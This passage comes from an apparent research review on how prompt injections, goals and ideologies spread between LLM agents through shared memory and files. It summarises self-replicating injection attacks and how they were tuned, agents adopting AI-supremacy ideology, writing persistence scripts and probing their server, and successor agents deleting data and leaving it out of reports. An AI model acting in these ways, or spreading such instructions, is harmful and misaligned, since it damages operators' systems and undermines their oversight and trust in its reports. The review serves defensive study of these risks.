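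A carrier could infect another agent only when it was asking the questions, which was half the time, so R is β/(2γ), where β is the chance of infection per conversation and γ is the chance of recovery per round. Agents recovered when newer images pushed the altered one out of the album, so the spread depended on album size. With one version of the image, 54% of agents were behaving harmfully in round 16 when albums held two images, 88% when they held six, and 78% when they held ten. Small albums soon dropped the altered image, and large ones held more harmless images that could be retrieved instead.

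Text instructions infected no agents in that set-up. Later the same year, Lee and Tiwari got text instructions to spread in chains of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents and in a simulated town of up to 50 GPT-4o agents. Each agent in the town recalled three memories at a time, ranked by relevance, recency and importance. A language model scored importance from 1 to 10. The planted instruction scored 1.9 on average and died out after about three turns. A version that was also written to manipulate the scoring got a 10 and reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns, so the ranking of memories determined whether R was above 1 in this town.

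Lee and Tiwari also found that GPT-3.5 was harder to infect than GPT-4o. GPT-4o ignored the attack in 66% of its failed infections, while GPT-3.5 did so in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or garbled the instruction, so its resistance was not due to greater care.

### What has changed since 2024

Developers now train their models to resist such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI trained to find successful injections and then used in training GPT-5.6. One family of attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10%. Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

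Attacks through shared memory are indirect, because they arrive in material that the agent reads while doing something else. OpenAI reports over 97% accuracy against indirect attacks on several benchmarks, but even a failure rate below 3% could still matter for an agent that reads hundreds of files. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI itself had said injections against AI browsers may never be fully solved.

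Changes in agents' memory since 2024 have favoured attackers. The agents of 2024 had only a short queue of images or a few recalled remarks. OpenClaw, the personal-agent system in which the AgentWorm attack spread, keeps a memory file that lasts from session to session. By default, OpenClaw stores whatever the model selects, without any check, and can contact public websites. Once an assistant adopts an instruction, it may therefore act on it in everything it writes afterwards.

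### Assistants that share only files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tests whether an attack can spread between assistants that have no common memory and cannot message each other. Each simulated person has one OpenClaw assistant with a private workspace and memory file. The assistants act only when their users ask them to read, write or edit something. Suppose Alice's assistant reads a report and later drafts a handover note. If Bob asks his assistant to read the note, it is the only link between the two assistants.

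The researchers built 36 such groups, half for work such as customer support and half for private activities such as planning social gatherings. Each had 3 to 12 people and ran for 10 to 20 time steps. One file in each group contained the attack, which combined a goal with instructions to remember that goal and pass it on. Some goals were harmless, such as preferring Coca-Cola, while others were to keep running the attacker's software. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model on 12 practice groups, then tested it without further tuning on the 36 new groups with new goals, running each group twice.

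| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop | Adoption per exposure | Practice runs used for tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% | 4,002 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% | 372 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% | 109 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% | 932 |

The groups averaged seven to eight assistants, so 38% is about three, often including the one that held the planted file. Some assistants stored the goal without the part that would have made them pass it on. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% stored the goal and 71% stored both.

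Most of the goals were preferences or false beliefs. When the researchers used only goals that would damage security, such as leaking data or weakening a firewall, the share of assistants that adopted them fell to 27% for Luna and 32% for Kimi, but stayed at 83% for GPT-OSS-120B and 91% for DeepSeek. The share that stored both the goal and the instruction to pass it on rose from 73% to 80% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 71% to 89% with DeepSeek, which contradicts the researchers' statement that every measure was equal or lower with these goals. The researchers ran each group only once in this test, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

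The shape of the sharing network hardly predicted what share of assistants became infected. Across the four models, the correlation between that share and measures such as group size, number of contacts and clustering was between −0.05 and 0.07. This is weak evidence against the eigenvalue theory, because all 36 networks were random graphs of similar density, with no pronounced hubs. Which files the first carrier happened to touch and who read them later mattered more. With Luna and Kimi, the attack could reach everyone in one group and nobody in another with the same workload.

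### Chains that end too soon

A chain of hops may stop because an assistant ignores the attack or leaves it out of its next file, or because the simulation ends. In a group of eight that runs for 14 steps, a fourth hop is hard to reach even for an attack that never fails, so the raw figures understate how far the attack could spread.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* borrows their solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It treats a chain as cut short if everyone was already infected, or if the run ended within three time steps of the last hop, because nine hops in ten took no longer than that. The estimated chance of getting past a given hop is then

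1 − d/n

where n is the number of runs that reached the hop and d the number that stopped there with time to spare. Suppose that ten runs reach the second hop, of which six go further, one stops and three are cut short. The raw chance of going further is 60%, and the corrected one is 90%. This is slightly generous, because it counts the three unfinished runs as if they had gone on. Leaving them out gives six in seven, or 86%.

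After the correction, the planted instruction would still be spreading at the seventh hop in 85% of DeepSeek runs and 73% of GPT-OSS-120B runs. The DeepSeek figure is based on very few observed failures, because 65 of its 69 runs were cut short. The estimates for Luna and Kimi are more reliable, because many of their chains died out before time ran out. On average, a run's longest chain had a 71% chance of gaining another hop with Luna and an 84% chance with Kimi, so the number of surviving chains halved about every two hops with Luna and every four with Kimi.

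### Exposure and adoption, measured separately

Most of the experiments on honest mistakes show the agent the bad entry directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also measured how often assistants came across the attack without being shown it. When a clean assistant read a file, the file carried the attack in 18% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. Once exposed, the assistant adopted the attack's goal in 69% to 100% of cases. When an assistant stayed clean, it was therefore usually because the file it read was clean, and much less often because it resisted the attack.

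The exposure rate is partly a result of the spread, since it rises as carriers write more infected files. The values 0.18 and 0.55 therefore can't be treated as fixed properties of an office. The rate at which carriers put the attack into new files is more basic, and it varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek reproduced the goal in 83% to 86% of the files they wrote as carriers, while Luna and Kimi did so about half as often.

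Halving the number of infected files that a carrier writes lowers R more than reducing adoption from 100% to 69% does. A model that adopts planted content but often leaves it out of the files it writes can therefore slow an outbreak more than a model that sometimes rejects the content. Nearly all of the 1,473 infected assistants still had both the goal and the instruction in memory up to 15 time steps later.

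In a larger version of the experiment, 256 of the 286 assistants that caught the attack from others (90%) were converted by the first infected file they read. The attack therefore behaved like a simple contagion, in which one source is enough. Luna was a partial exception, since 15 of the 17 assistants that read at least one infected file and never adopted the goal ran on it. One of them read six infected versions.

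### Thirty assistants and a few busy files

That larger version had three groups of 30 people, with about 190 tasks spread over up to 60 time steps. Three assistants in each group started with a planted file, and each model ran once in each group. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants with Luna, 77% to 97% with Kimi, and 90% to 100% with the other two. The longest chain was eight hops, with Kimi, one of the two more resistant models.

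To estimate R, the researchers traced each infection to the last infected source the assistant had read. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps infected an average of 1.3 others with Luna, 1.6 with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek, and 2.1 with Kimi. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's average would be about 1.4. R then fell below 1 with every model as clean assistants ran out.

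These values are far below those in the projection by Zhang and colleagues and imply a herd-immunity threshold of only 24% to 53%. But they aren't estimates of R for a real office, because an R above 1 was partly a design choice. The researchers arranged the reading schedule so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone, and between two and six independent files could carry the attack to each assistant. The comparison between models is more informative, since all four faced the same schedule.

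Transmission was very uneven. Of all carriers, 53% infected nobody, and the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. This was partly because late carriers had little time to infect anyone, but even among assistants infected in the first 30 steps, 43% infected nobody and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions. An assistant's position in the network affected how many others it infected, but made little difference to whether it caught the attack. Among assistants with similar amounts of work, 93% of the well-connected and 92% of the others became carriers.

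This pattern was weaker with Luna. None of its assistants infected more than three others, and the number each infected varied no more than chance would produce. Protecting the most widely read agents should therefore help operators more if their model resembles Kimi or DeepSeek than if it resembles Luna.

A single file could spread as many infections as a single assistant. In one DeepSeek run, an assistant wrote a file at step 5 that directly infected 14 other assistants over the next 41 steps. Counting the assistants that those 14 then infected, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. An infected file that converted a reader typically did so within three steps of being written, so most of the danger from an ordinary file passed quickly. But a widely shared file stayed dangerous long after its author had finished.

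In another DeepSeek run, one of the three starting assistants read its planted file and never adopted the goal, but left the file in place, as agent D did in the online shop. Three others later read the same file, and all three became carriers. They and the assistants downstream of them made up 25 of the 28 infections. In a run with GPT-OSS-120B, one line of infection produced no new carriers for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants, because its files were still in circulation.

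### The attacker's service, and a screen for memories

In all these tests, carriers sent the files they wrote to a service run by the attacker, which restored the planted instruction to its full wording and returned the files. An assistant therefore had to remember only the goal and a short instruction. The service also received the documents, and at least 96% of carriers sent it one or more. A company could block this version of the attack by letting its assistants contact only approved sites.

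The researchers tested a version without the service on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 groups. It infected 21% of assistants. It infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second hop in 30%, and reached a third in 12%. The gap between these results and the main ones isn't due purely to the service, because the researchers also used a different model and did less tuning.

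Without the service, the attack weakened mainly because carriers left it out. They omitted it from 32% of their files at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. Of the files that included it, 72% to 80% kept the exact wording of the instruction to pass it on. The later figures come from small samples, but they suggest that a planted instruction is more likely to disappear from a chain than to weaken gradually through rewording.

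The attack also depends on the assistant saving an instruction, so the researchers tried a classifier that inspects each memory file before the assistant stores it. They first had it check whether a memory contained instructions aimed at the agent. It flagged all 104 infected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 that contained legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before every order. They then had it check whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user. It still flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but only 4 of the 24 with legitimate instructions.

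That is a good result for a check that takes little compute, but nobody had designed the attack to evade it. The classifier also missed four of five false beliefs that came without an instruction. It would probably let through the claim "the payment test is broken", though it might stop the instruction "skip it".

### Five memory systems and one planted instruction

OpenClaw's memory is a plain text file, while other memory systems process what they store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them. The researchers built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, such as making payments, booking travel and sending messages. The planted instruction appeared once, in a tool's output, usually during the first task. The researchers recorded whether the memory system stored the instruction, whether later tasks retrieved it, and whether the agent obeyed it.

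The researchers tested a plain version of the attack and a version tuned to each memory system. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Luna for sequences in which all tasks were of the same kind.

| Memory system | What it returns to the agent | Later tasks that retrieved the attack, plain → tuned | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed, plain → tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% |
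| Memora | Facts, with links to whole sessions | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% |
| Letta | Core notes shown every time, plus search results | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% |
| Graphiti | Facts from a graph of people and things | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% |

Four of the systems stored the plain attack in at least 98% of cases, so the differences between them arose after storage. Graphiti kept the full text of each session but returned only short facts drawn from it, and in one banking sequence those facts left out the attack. In Memora, a search could find a harmless fact, follow its link to the original session, and return the planted text as well. Mem0 stored the plain attack only 61% of the time, probably because a language model chooses which facts to keep and sometimes leaves out the attack.

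In the tests of honest consolidation, agents did better with complete histories than with distilled lessons, but in these experiments the systems that returned whole sessions exposed the agent to the attack most often. A designer who keeps full records for accuracy may have to accept more exposure or inspect the text when the system retrieves it.

Letta's core notes appear in every session, and its results look close to all-or-nothing. The agent obeyed the plain attack at least once in 17% of sequences, and it obeyed in 15% of all later tasks. This suggests that an attack that entered the core notes affected most of the tasks that followed. An average adoption rate alone would not show this pattern.

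Most tests started with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. When the researchers first loaded about 48 ordinary conversations and then ran tasks of mixed kinds, the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction fell from 14% to zero with Letta, and from 8% to 5% with Memora. The harmless entries competed with the instruction for space in the agent's context, as the extra images did in *Agent Smith*. The agent using Memora still obeyed at least once in 45% of those sequences of tasks.

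Yang and colleagues studied one agent at a time, so they did not measure R. But each task began with a fresh context window, and the agent knew about earlier tasks only through memory. A second agent with the same model and access to the same store would be in much the same position. The attack also multiplied inside the store, because an agent that obeyed it left a record of doing so. With A-MEM, a later copy appeared in 40% of the retrievals that contained the plain attack and 63% of those that contained the tuned attack. In a team, other agents could read each of those copies.

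### What a tuned attack says about ordinary risk

Tuning made Luna more likely to obey the attack. When Luna retrieved the plain attack in *MemoryDojo*, it obeyed 14% to 24% of the time, depending on the memory system. With the tuned version, it obeyed 29% to 64% of the time, an increase by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. If adoption in *Share-Borne AI Virus* fell by a similar factor without tuning, Luna's R of 1.3 would drop to between 0.5 and 1.0, and the outbreaks would die out. This estimate is rough because the two experiments define adoption differently and tuning also affects how often carriers pass the attack on.

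The results in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also depend on when the researchers stopped tuning the attack. They continued until it reached a second hop in more than half of the practice runs, so the final test predictably exceeded 50% for every model. The number of practice runs needed is a better measure of resistance. GPT-OSS-120B took 109 and Luna took 4,002. The researchers gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs, when about 20% were reaching a second hop. They expect that more tuning would have succeeded, but did not check. Even for Luna, the calls to the model cost less than $200, which would not deter a serious attacker.

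A casual attacker would succeed less often than one who uses automated tuning. In OpenAI's tests against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. Results from automated tuning show what a determined attacker could achieve, and an operator who handles payments or private records should plan for that. They are much less useful for estimating how often a team will face such an attack.

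The experiments provide even less evidence about honest mistakes. Nobody tunes a false lesson as an attacker tunes an injection, and it contains no order to copy itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash often left the attack out of its files despite such an order, and would presumably repeat an incidental remark less often. But a false lesson also lacks the features that give an attack away. Training against injections teaches a model to distrust commands from unfamiliar sources, which does not help it doubt another team member's report about a test. The findings on files are the most likely to apply to honest mistakes, since a widely read file keeps exposing new readers to an error whether an attacker or a team member wrote it.

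Some tuning may also occur without an attacker. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report from OpenAI that adversarial training of its models produced injections that copied themselves into emails and files, with no effects outside simulated tools. A memory system that collects thousands of lessons and promotes the ones agents reuse most applies a weaker selection of the same kind. It could favour false lessons that are easy to repeat, but neither experiment let entries compete in this way.

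## Experiments on the spread of goals and values

The experiments on planted instructions mostly measured whether an agent stored a goal or obeyed an order. An agent can do both without otherwise changing what it pursues. Value drift in a team is a change in what its agents pursue that their operator did not choose and that outlasts the conversation where it began. In the online shop, it could start with the entry "a passing build matters more than complete tests". If agent B then deletes slow tests from code that the entry never mentioned, B has adopted a priority rather than just followed an order.

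### Telling a new value from an act

An agent that writes "passing builds come first" in its notes may be doing what a colleague asked, playing a role that the conversation suggested, or applying a new priority. Its later behavior can help distinguish these. An agent following a request stops once it has met the request, and an agent playing a role usually drops the role when the setting changes. A new priority should still show in a fresh session, on an unrelated task, and when acting on it takes time from assigned work.

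Even a real change of this kind is shallower than it would be in a person. Wu and colleagues define a deviation as a change in one session's behavior while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. If an operator restarts the agent with clean files, its original priorities return. A changed value therefore lasts only as long as the agent keeps reading the text that contains it, which can be a long time in a team with shared memory.

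In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) run a test in which the second session has no transcript of the first, so anything that carries over must have come through a saved file. They use a separate category for claims that came up in the first conversation but were never saved to a file.

Such a test can show that a file influences later sessions, but not what kind of influence it has. An agent may follow an instruction in its notes without sharing the priority behind it. The notes may also contain an idea only because someone told the agent to record what its colleagues said.

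### Six coding agents and an ideology

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that cause agents to pass them on once adopted. They first studied a team of six coding agents with a shared workspace and a queue of tasks. Each agent ran for 30 turns. Five started without the ideology being tested and could write files, run commands, message each other and keep notes in a MEMORY.md file. The sixth could only send messages. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before any conversation, gave it the ideology and the drive to spread it.

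Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The harmful ones were AI supremacy over humans and the dominance of one country, which the researchers tested with China, the United States and Germany. Another language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote the prompts over about nine generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

Near the end, the clean agents learned that their context was about to disappear and had one last turn to record what was important to them. A judge model then scored each MEMORY.md from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption.

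When the first agent could message everyone, AI supremacy spread to DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The benign ideologies spread much more widely. In the other topology, the first agent could message only one colleague, who could message the remaining four. Adoption was low because the idea usually failed at the second hop. This is partly a result of how the researchers selected the prompts, which they had developed in the fully connected team, where a single hop was enough.

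The ideologies changed what some agents worked on. A team running on Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to interpret whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, although it had no email. Gemini agents under the AI supremacy prompt dropped their tasks and wrote start-up scripts to keep the ideology in place. They also discussed how to convert or isolate colleagues that had not adopted it. Agents that had started without the ideology also discussed this among themselves. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent ran commands that probed the cloud server the team ran on.

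### What the notes can prove

Papadopoulos and colleagues chose MEMORY.md as their measure after trying two others. A judge that read the whole session gave noisy results, because agents sometimes seemed to embrace an ideology in messages without really adopting it. When questioned at the end of the session, some models reacted with surprise, because they had until then received only task messages. The researchers hoped that a notes file, which is something like a private scratchpad, would better reflect what the agent was actually pursuing.

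The score is still an uncertain measure of whether an agent's values changed. The clean agents had instructions to log ideas from teammates, so an entry about whales might only show that an agent was following them. The judging rules allow for this by giving only a 1 to an agent that just relays a story about whales. But the prompt for AI welfare led the first agent to ask its colleagues which rights machines are owed, and the judge gave the top score of 3 to notes that proposed specific rights. An agent could therefore score 3 by answering the question and recording its answer, with no change in its values. The published notes of a GPT-5.4 agent read much like a list of such answers.

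This measure can also miss effects. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing to memory in the AI welfare test, apparently because it handled the tools poorly, so it counts as unaffected whatever it said or did. The evolutionary procedure selected prompts by the judge's scores, so it would favour any prompt that happened to produce the kind of notes the judge scores highly.

The finding that harmful ideologies spread less well is more reliable, because they did worse even though their test was easier in one respect. An agent could score a 3 for AI supremacy by writing instructions for other agents to resist human control, so passing the message on could count as full adoption. The whale test required the agent's own arguments or projects.

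The style of the notes is another reason to suspect role-play. Many were full of talk about consciousness, resonance, networks of nodes and survival across memory wipes, whatever the ideology was about. This style did not come from selection, since themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the prompts Kimi wrote from scratch and 99% of the evolved ones, and resonance appeared in 29% and 22%. But when the researchers removed these themes, the harmful ideologies spread less well on average. They suggest that the style may make a harmful idea more palatable, as a mild form of jailbreak. If so, some agents may have been playing a part in a science-fiction story. Whether they were role-playing makes little immediate difference to an operator whose server they are altering, but it affects how long the behaviour is likely to last after the conversation ends.

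### Ten hops across memory wipes

The second setting tests this. Two agents meet, exchange messages for ten turns each, and then lose access to the conversation. Each agent has its own computer with two files it can edit, modelled on OpenClaw: an empty MEMORY.md and a SOUL.md, whose text the system inserts into the agent's system prompt at every start. If the clean agent's files contain the idea and a reason to spread it after the meeting, that agent becomes a carrier and meets a clean agent in the next round. R is above 1 if each carrier meets more than 1/p clean agents, where p is the chance of transmission per meeting.

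Most of the prompts from the coding team worked poorly in this setting. The prompts for AI supremacy and German dominance did not convert even the first agent. Three other ideologies lasted through ten hops, but agents showed little sign of them when the researchers asked indirectly, for example by requesting advice on shutting down a group of old AI agents.

The researchers therefore developed new prompts and selected those whose ideology still showed in such answers. Some kept their content mostly intact for ten hops, but many did not. In one chain, the claim that AI systems are better than people at deciding how to reach a goal turned into a habit of waiting for humans to set the goal. Advocacy of AI rights faded into treating the next agent as real. Praise for American technology became the observation that the agents' computers ran on Linux.

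The ideology drifted for two main reasons. Agents were reluctant to overwrite the default SOUL.md, so the ideology merged with that file's advice to be helpful. Each agent also retold the idea in its own words, and the idea tended to shift towards a version that agents found easier to accept. The rate of transmission did not fall as the ideology faded. An operator who counted files containing a request to pass something on would have seen no drop in R, even though the original value had almost disappeared.

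The evolutionary procedure got around this by producing ideologies that included an instruction to copy them exactly. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its SOUL.md with the full text, while Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to pass on separate files. Ideologies that spread this way resemble the planted instructions that OpenClaw assistants copied into exchanged files. An accidental shift in priorities would come with no such instruction, so it should be much more likely to change or fade as agents retell it.

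Agents did not always copy the idea exactly, and some of their changes helped it spread. The researchers ran four other prompts, each asking the agent to perform a particular action, for 20 hops. They erased every file except SOUL.md between hops, so changes could accumulate only there. For two of the four prompts, some of the final versions infected more agents than the original did. Successful changes included naming a trusted agent as the source, softening an order into a suggestion, and explaining why the practice was worth continuing.

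### Why the standing-instructions file matters

Those four action prompts were instructions to create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, label all submitted code as agent-managed, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. SOUL.md was the file that mattered most, since about 88% of later carriers had stored the content there and the rest had stored it only in other files.

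| Where the carrier had the content | New carrier produced | Carrier did not pass it on | Other agent did not take it up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent, planted by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Carriers with the content in SOUL.md received it as part of their instructions every time they started. The others had to open the right file first, and they often ignored the request to spread the content even after opening it. Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from this difference in how often carriers tried to pass the content on. When they tried, they succeeded about 71% of the time if the content was in SOUL.md and about 55% if it was elsewhere. In the formula R = w × r × a, the choice of file mainly changed how much the carrier sent out.

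The agents chose where to store the content, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of storage location. An agent that kept the content out of SOUL.md may have been less convinced by it to begin with, and so less eager to spread it. Either way, it is sensible to prevent agents from editing the file that sets their standing instructions, so that they cannot add content from a passing conversation to it.

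### Idle, busy and warned agents

Agents with nothing to do were the easiest to infect, especially if their SOUL.md said only that their identity was not yet defined. A coding task reduced transmission, but mostly because carriers worked on their project files and did not pass the content on. Low transmission in a busy team is therefore weak evidence that its agents resist the content. An operator may see few new carriers while existing ones keep the content in their files until the work runs out. A detailed personality did not protect agents either, and one playing a pirate adopted the installation script in character.

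Capability alone did not predict resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the agent that started with the content in its SOUL.md refused it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action prompts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The most effective defence was a paragraph at the end of SOUL.md. It warned that some agents carried ideas designed to spread, and told agents to refuse any request that asked them both to do something and to pass the request on. The action prompts stopped spreading when this paragraph was included. Some warned agents even persuaded carriers to clean up their own files. The researchers then tried to defeat the warning with more than 150 new prompts over 15 generations, but none got past the first hop.

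This test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and every prompt that spread depended on an explicit request to pass something on, which is what the warning describes. The warning would probably do little against the shop's line about passing builds, which includes no request to repeat it. The experiments also did not measure the warning's side effects. Agents in a team have good reasons to ask each other to pass things on, and the written warnings that Peigné and colleagues tested made agents refuse many harmless requests.

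### A social network where nothing spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to test whether such ideas could spread among strangers. An agent that had not seen the idea browsed posts, one of which contained it. If the agent saved the idea, the researchers wiped its context, moved the clock forward two hours and let it post again. The next agent read that post.

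No agent at the second hop adopted any of the ideas, even when SOUL.md files were empty and the message was a harmless one about belonging to the network. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts competed for their attention. Agents that adopted the idea wrote new posts that mixed it with themes from the rest of the site, and these posts persuaded no other agents. The only partial success came from a script that overwrote SOUL.md when an agent ran it. On Gemini 3 Flash, the script spread across one hop about 60% of the time. Because it doesn't rely on persuasion, it is closer to ordinary malware than to a change of values.

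The simulation may have understated the risk because agents often recognised the same few names when they returned, which gave them less reason to repeat themselves. But a search of the real Moltbook gave a similar result. The researchers started with 1.4 million posts up to 18 March 2026 and removed a large spam campaign, which left 0.7 million. They then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that seemed designed to spread an idea.

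They looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning. In nearly every group, one agent or a handful had written most of the posts. In the most prominent campaign, posts invited agents to post in a particular forum and to copy the invitation into their future posts. Seven accounts with almost identical schedules drove the campaign, and when they stopped, the other posts soon stopped too. Some agents had followed the invitation, but there was no sign that they had recruited others.

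An invented religion called Crustafarianism was the one partial exception. It drew more independent activity, some of which continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people, so human owners may have steered their agents towards it. The search covered only public posts with fairly explicit requests, so it could not detect a preference that agents picked up and kept only in their private files.

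Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such ideas are a real but currently limited threat. Prompts that spread take effort to develop and often fail on other models. An attacker usually has simpler options, such as flooding a network with posts or taking over the one computer that a coding team shares. The researchers expect the danger to grow if companies run many specialised agents, because an attacker may then be able to reach an agent with special permissions only through several others. Once many agents carry an idea, an operator would have to reset most of them at about the same time, or the remaining carriers would reinfect those that had been reset, as in an SIS epidemic.

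### Finishing someone else's harmful work

An agent can also act as if its values had changed without any sign that they have. RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios by Wu and colleagues, tests whether an agent will complete harmful work it finds half done. The scenarios cover areas such as incident response, medical communication and finance, and each offers both a harmful action and a safe way to resolve the problem.

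Each model faced three versions of every scenario. In the first, it received a legitimate task. In the second, a user directly asked for the harmful action. In the third, it received a history in which it appeared to have already accepted the harmful request, looked into the situation and prepared the harmful action, followed by a single new message, "Continue". A version of Qwen with weakened safety training had written these histories. Harmful actions counted only if the tested model itself carried them out, as recorded in a protected log.

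| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The difference between the last two columns matters most for a team. GLM-5.3 refused or otherwise failed to carry out four in five direct requests, but it carried out more than half of the same actions when it seemed to have already started them. Testing models only with direct requests for harmful actions would not reveal this. The comparison is not very informative for Qwen, because it obeyed nearly every direct request.

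The agents seem to have taken over the prepared action more than the aim behind it. The researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 Flash using a shortened history, which still contained the harmful request but often no complete action after it. DeepSeek then caused harm in none of 60 runs, compared with 85% of runs with the full history. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the shortened history ended on a complete action, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in the middle of reasoning or text. DeepSeek never chose the safe solution either, so its result does not prove good judgement. It timed out in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

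Wu and colleagues stress that they have not shown a self-sustaining cascade, since no agent in the benchmark produced harmful work that another then picked up. Each model ran each scenario only once per version, and a result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The benchmark also presented the history as the agent's own past, and a note from a colleague might influence the agent less.

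### A goal left for a successor

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), which Lin and colleagues cite in their survey, comes closer to testing shared memory. It examines whether an agent with a harmful goal that it cannot yet carry out will leave that goal for a later agent. In one scenario, the first agent believes that a folder of documentation is dangerous but has no permission to delete anything, so it writes a note to memory. A later agent, which has ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and permission to delete files, reads the note and deletes the team's only copy of the documentation.

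The researchers built 20 such scenarios and tested 11 models, giving the first agent its goal through the system prompt. They counted a run as a success only if the first agent recorded the goal and the second agent then carried out the harmful action. Across the ten models they could test fully, this happened in 58% of runs when the prompt stated the goal. The rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never happened when the first agent had ordinary instructions.

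A second version described only what the first agent believed and valued, with no mention of the goal or of leaving notes for a successor. The harmful action still followed in 18% of runs. This is better evidence on values, since the agent had to work out both the goal and a way to pursue it. But the prompts did contain some hints. One published example describes an agent that keeps working notes because similar situations recur. An automated search had also looked for the most effective prompt for each model and scenario. Das and colleagues claim only that this kind of spread can happen and don't estimate how often it would.

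The researchers ran the second session both with and without a suitable opportunity for the harmful action, which gives some evidence of whether the second agent had adopted the goal or was just following a note. The agent attempted the action in 72% of runs with an opportunity and 32% of runs without one, for instance when it lacked permission or a monitor was watching. An agent that had adopted the goal might be expected to wait, so the 32% looks more like rote obedience. However, when the action succeeded in the version with a stated goal, the agent left it out of its report to the user 53% of the time. This could be a sign of concealment, but the rate varied much more by scenario than by model, and some notes may have led to actions that seemed too routine to mention.

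The influence could last. In ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers placed up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. These sessions could add notes but not delete any. Memory grew substantially in eight of the ten combinations, and in five of those eight the goal was almost as effective at the end as at the start. In the other three, which had the most harmful goals, it faded. In one of these, the agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as an attempt to plant a goal and wrote a warning next to it, and no agent acted on the goal after that. A single sceptical agent can therefore protect later ones if it writes down its doubts, which agent D in the online shop did not do.

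A more capable successor was not always safer. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the harmful action in two of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in all eight when the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash had written it. Sol seldom recorded the harmful goal in its own notes, but it readily followed a note that contained it. An organisation that upgrades its model but keeps the old memory can therefore get behaviour that the new model would rarely have started by itself.

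Removing the memory tool did not stop the goal from spreading. Agents wrote it to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, under names that suggested a handover document or standing practice. But the later agent had to come across the file during its own task, and the harmful action followed in only 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same combinations with memory. Screening notes before storage also reduced the spread without stopping it. The drop to 11% fits the difference between SOUL.md and other files in *Mind Viruses*. In both studies, text that loaded automatically was far more dangerous than text an agent had to find.

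Das and colleagues argue, but did not test, that a warning like the one in *Mind Viruses* would work less well against such notes because they contain no request to spread. Without that request, a long chain is also less likely, since the second agent has no particular reason to write the goal down again. The study followed each goal to only one successor.

### Traits that no reader can see

All of these experiments depend on text that a person could read and object to. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a preference can pass between models through text unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then used the lists to train a "student", a second copy of the original model. The student then named the owl its favourite animal in more than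 60% of answers, up from 12%.

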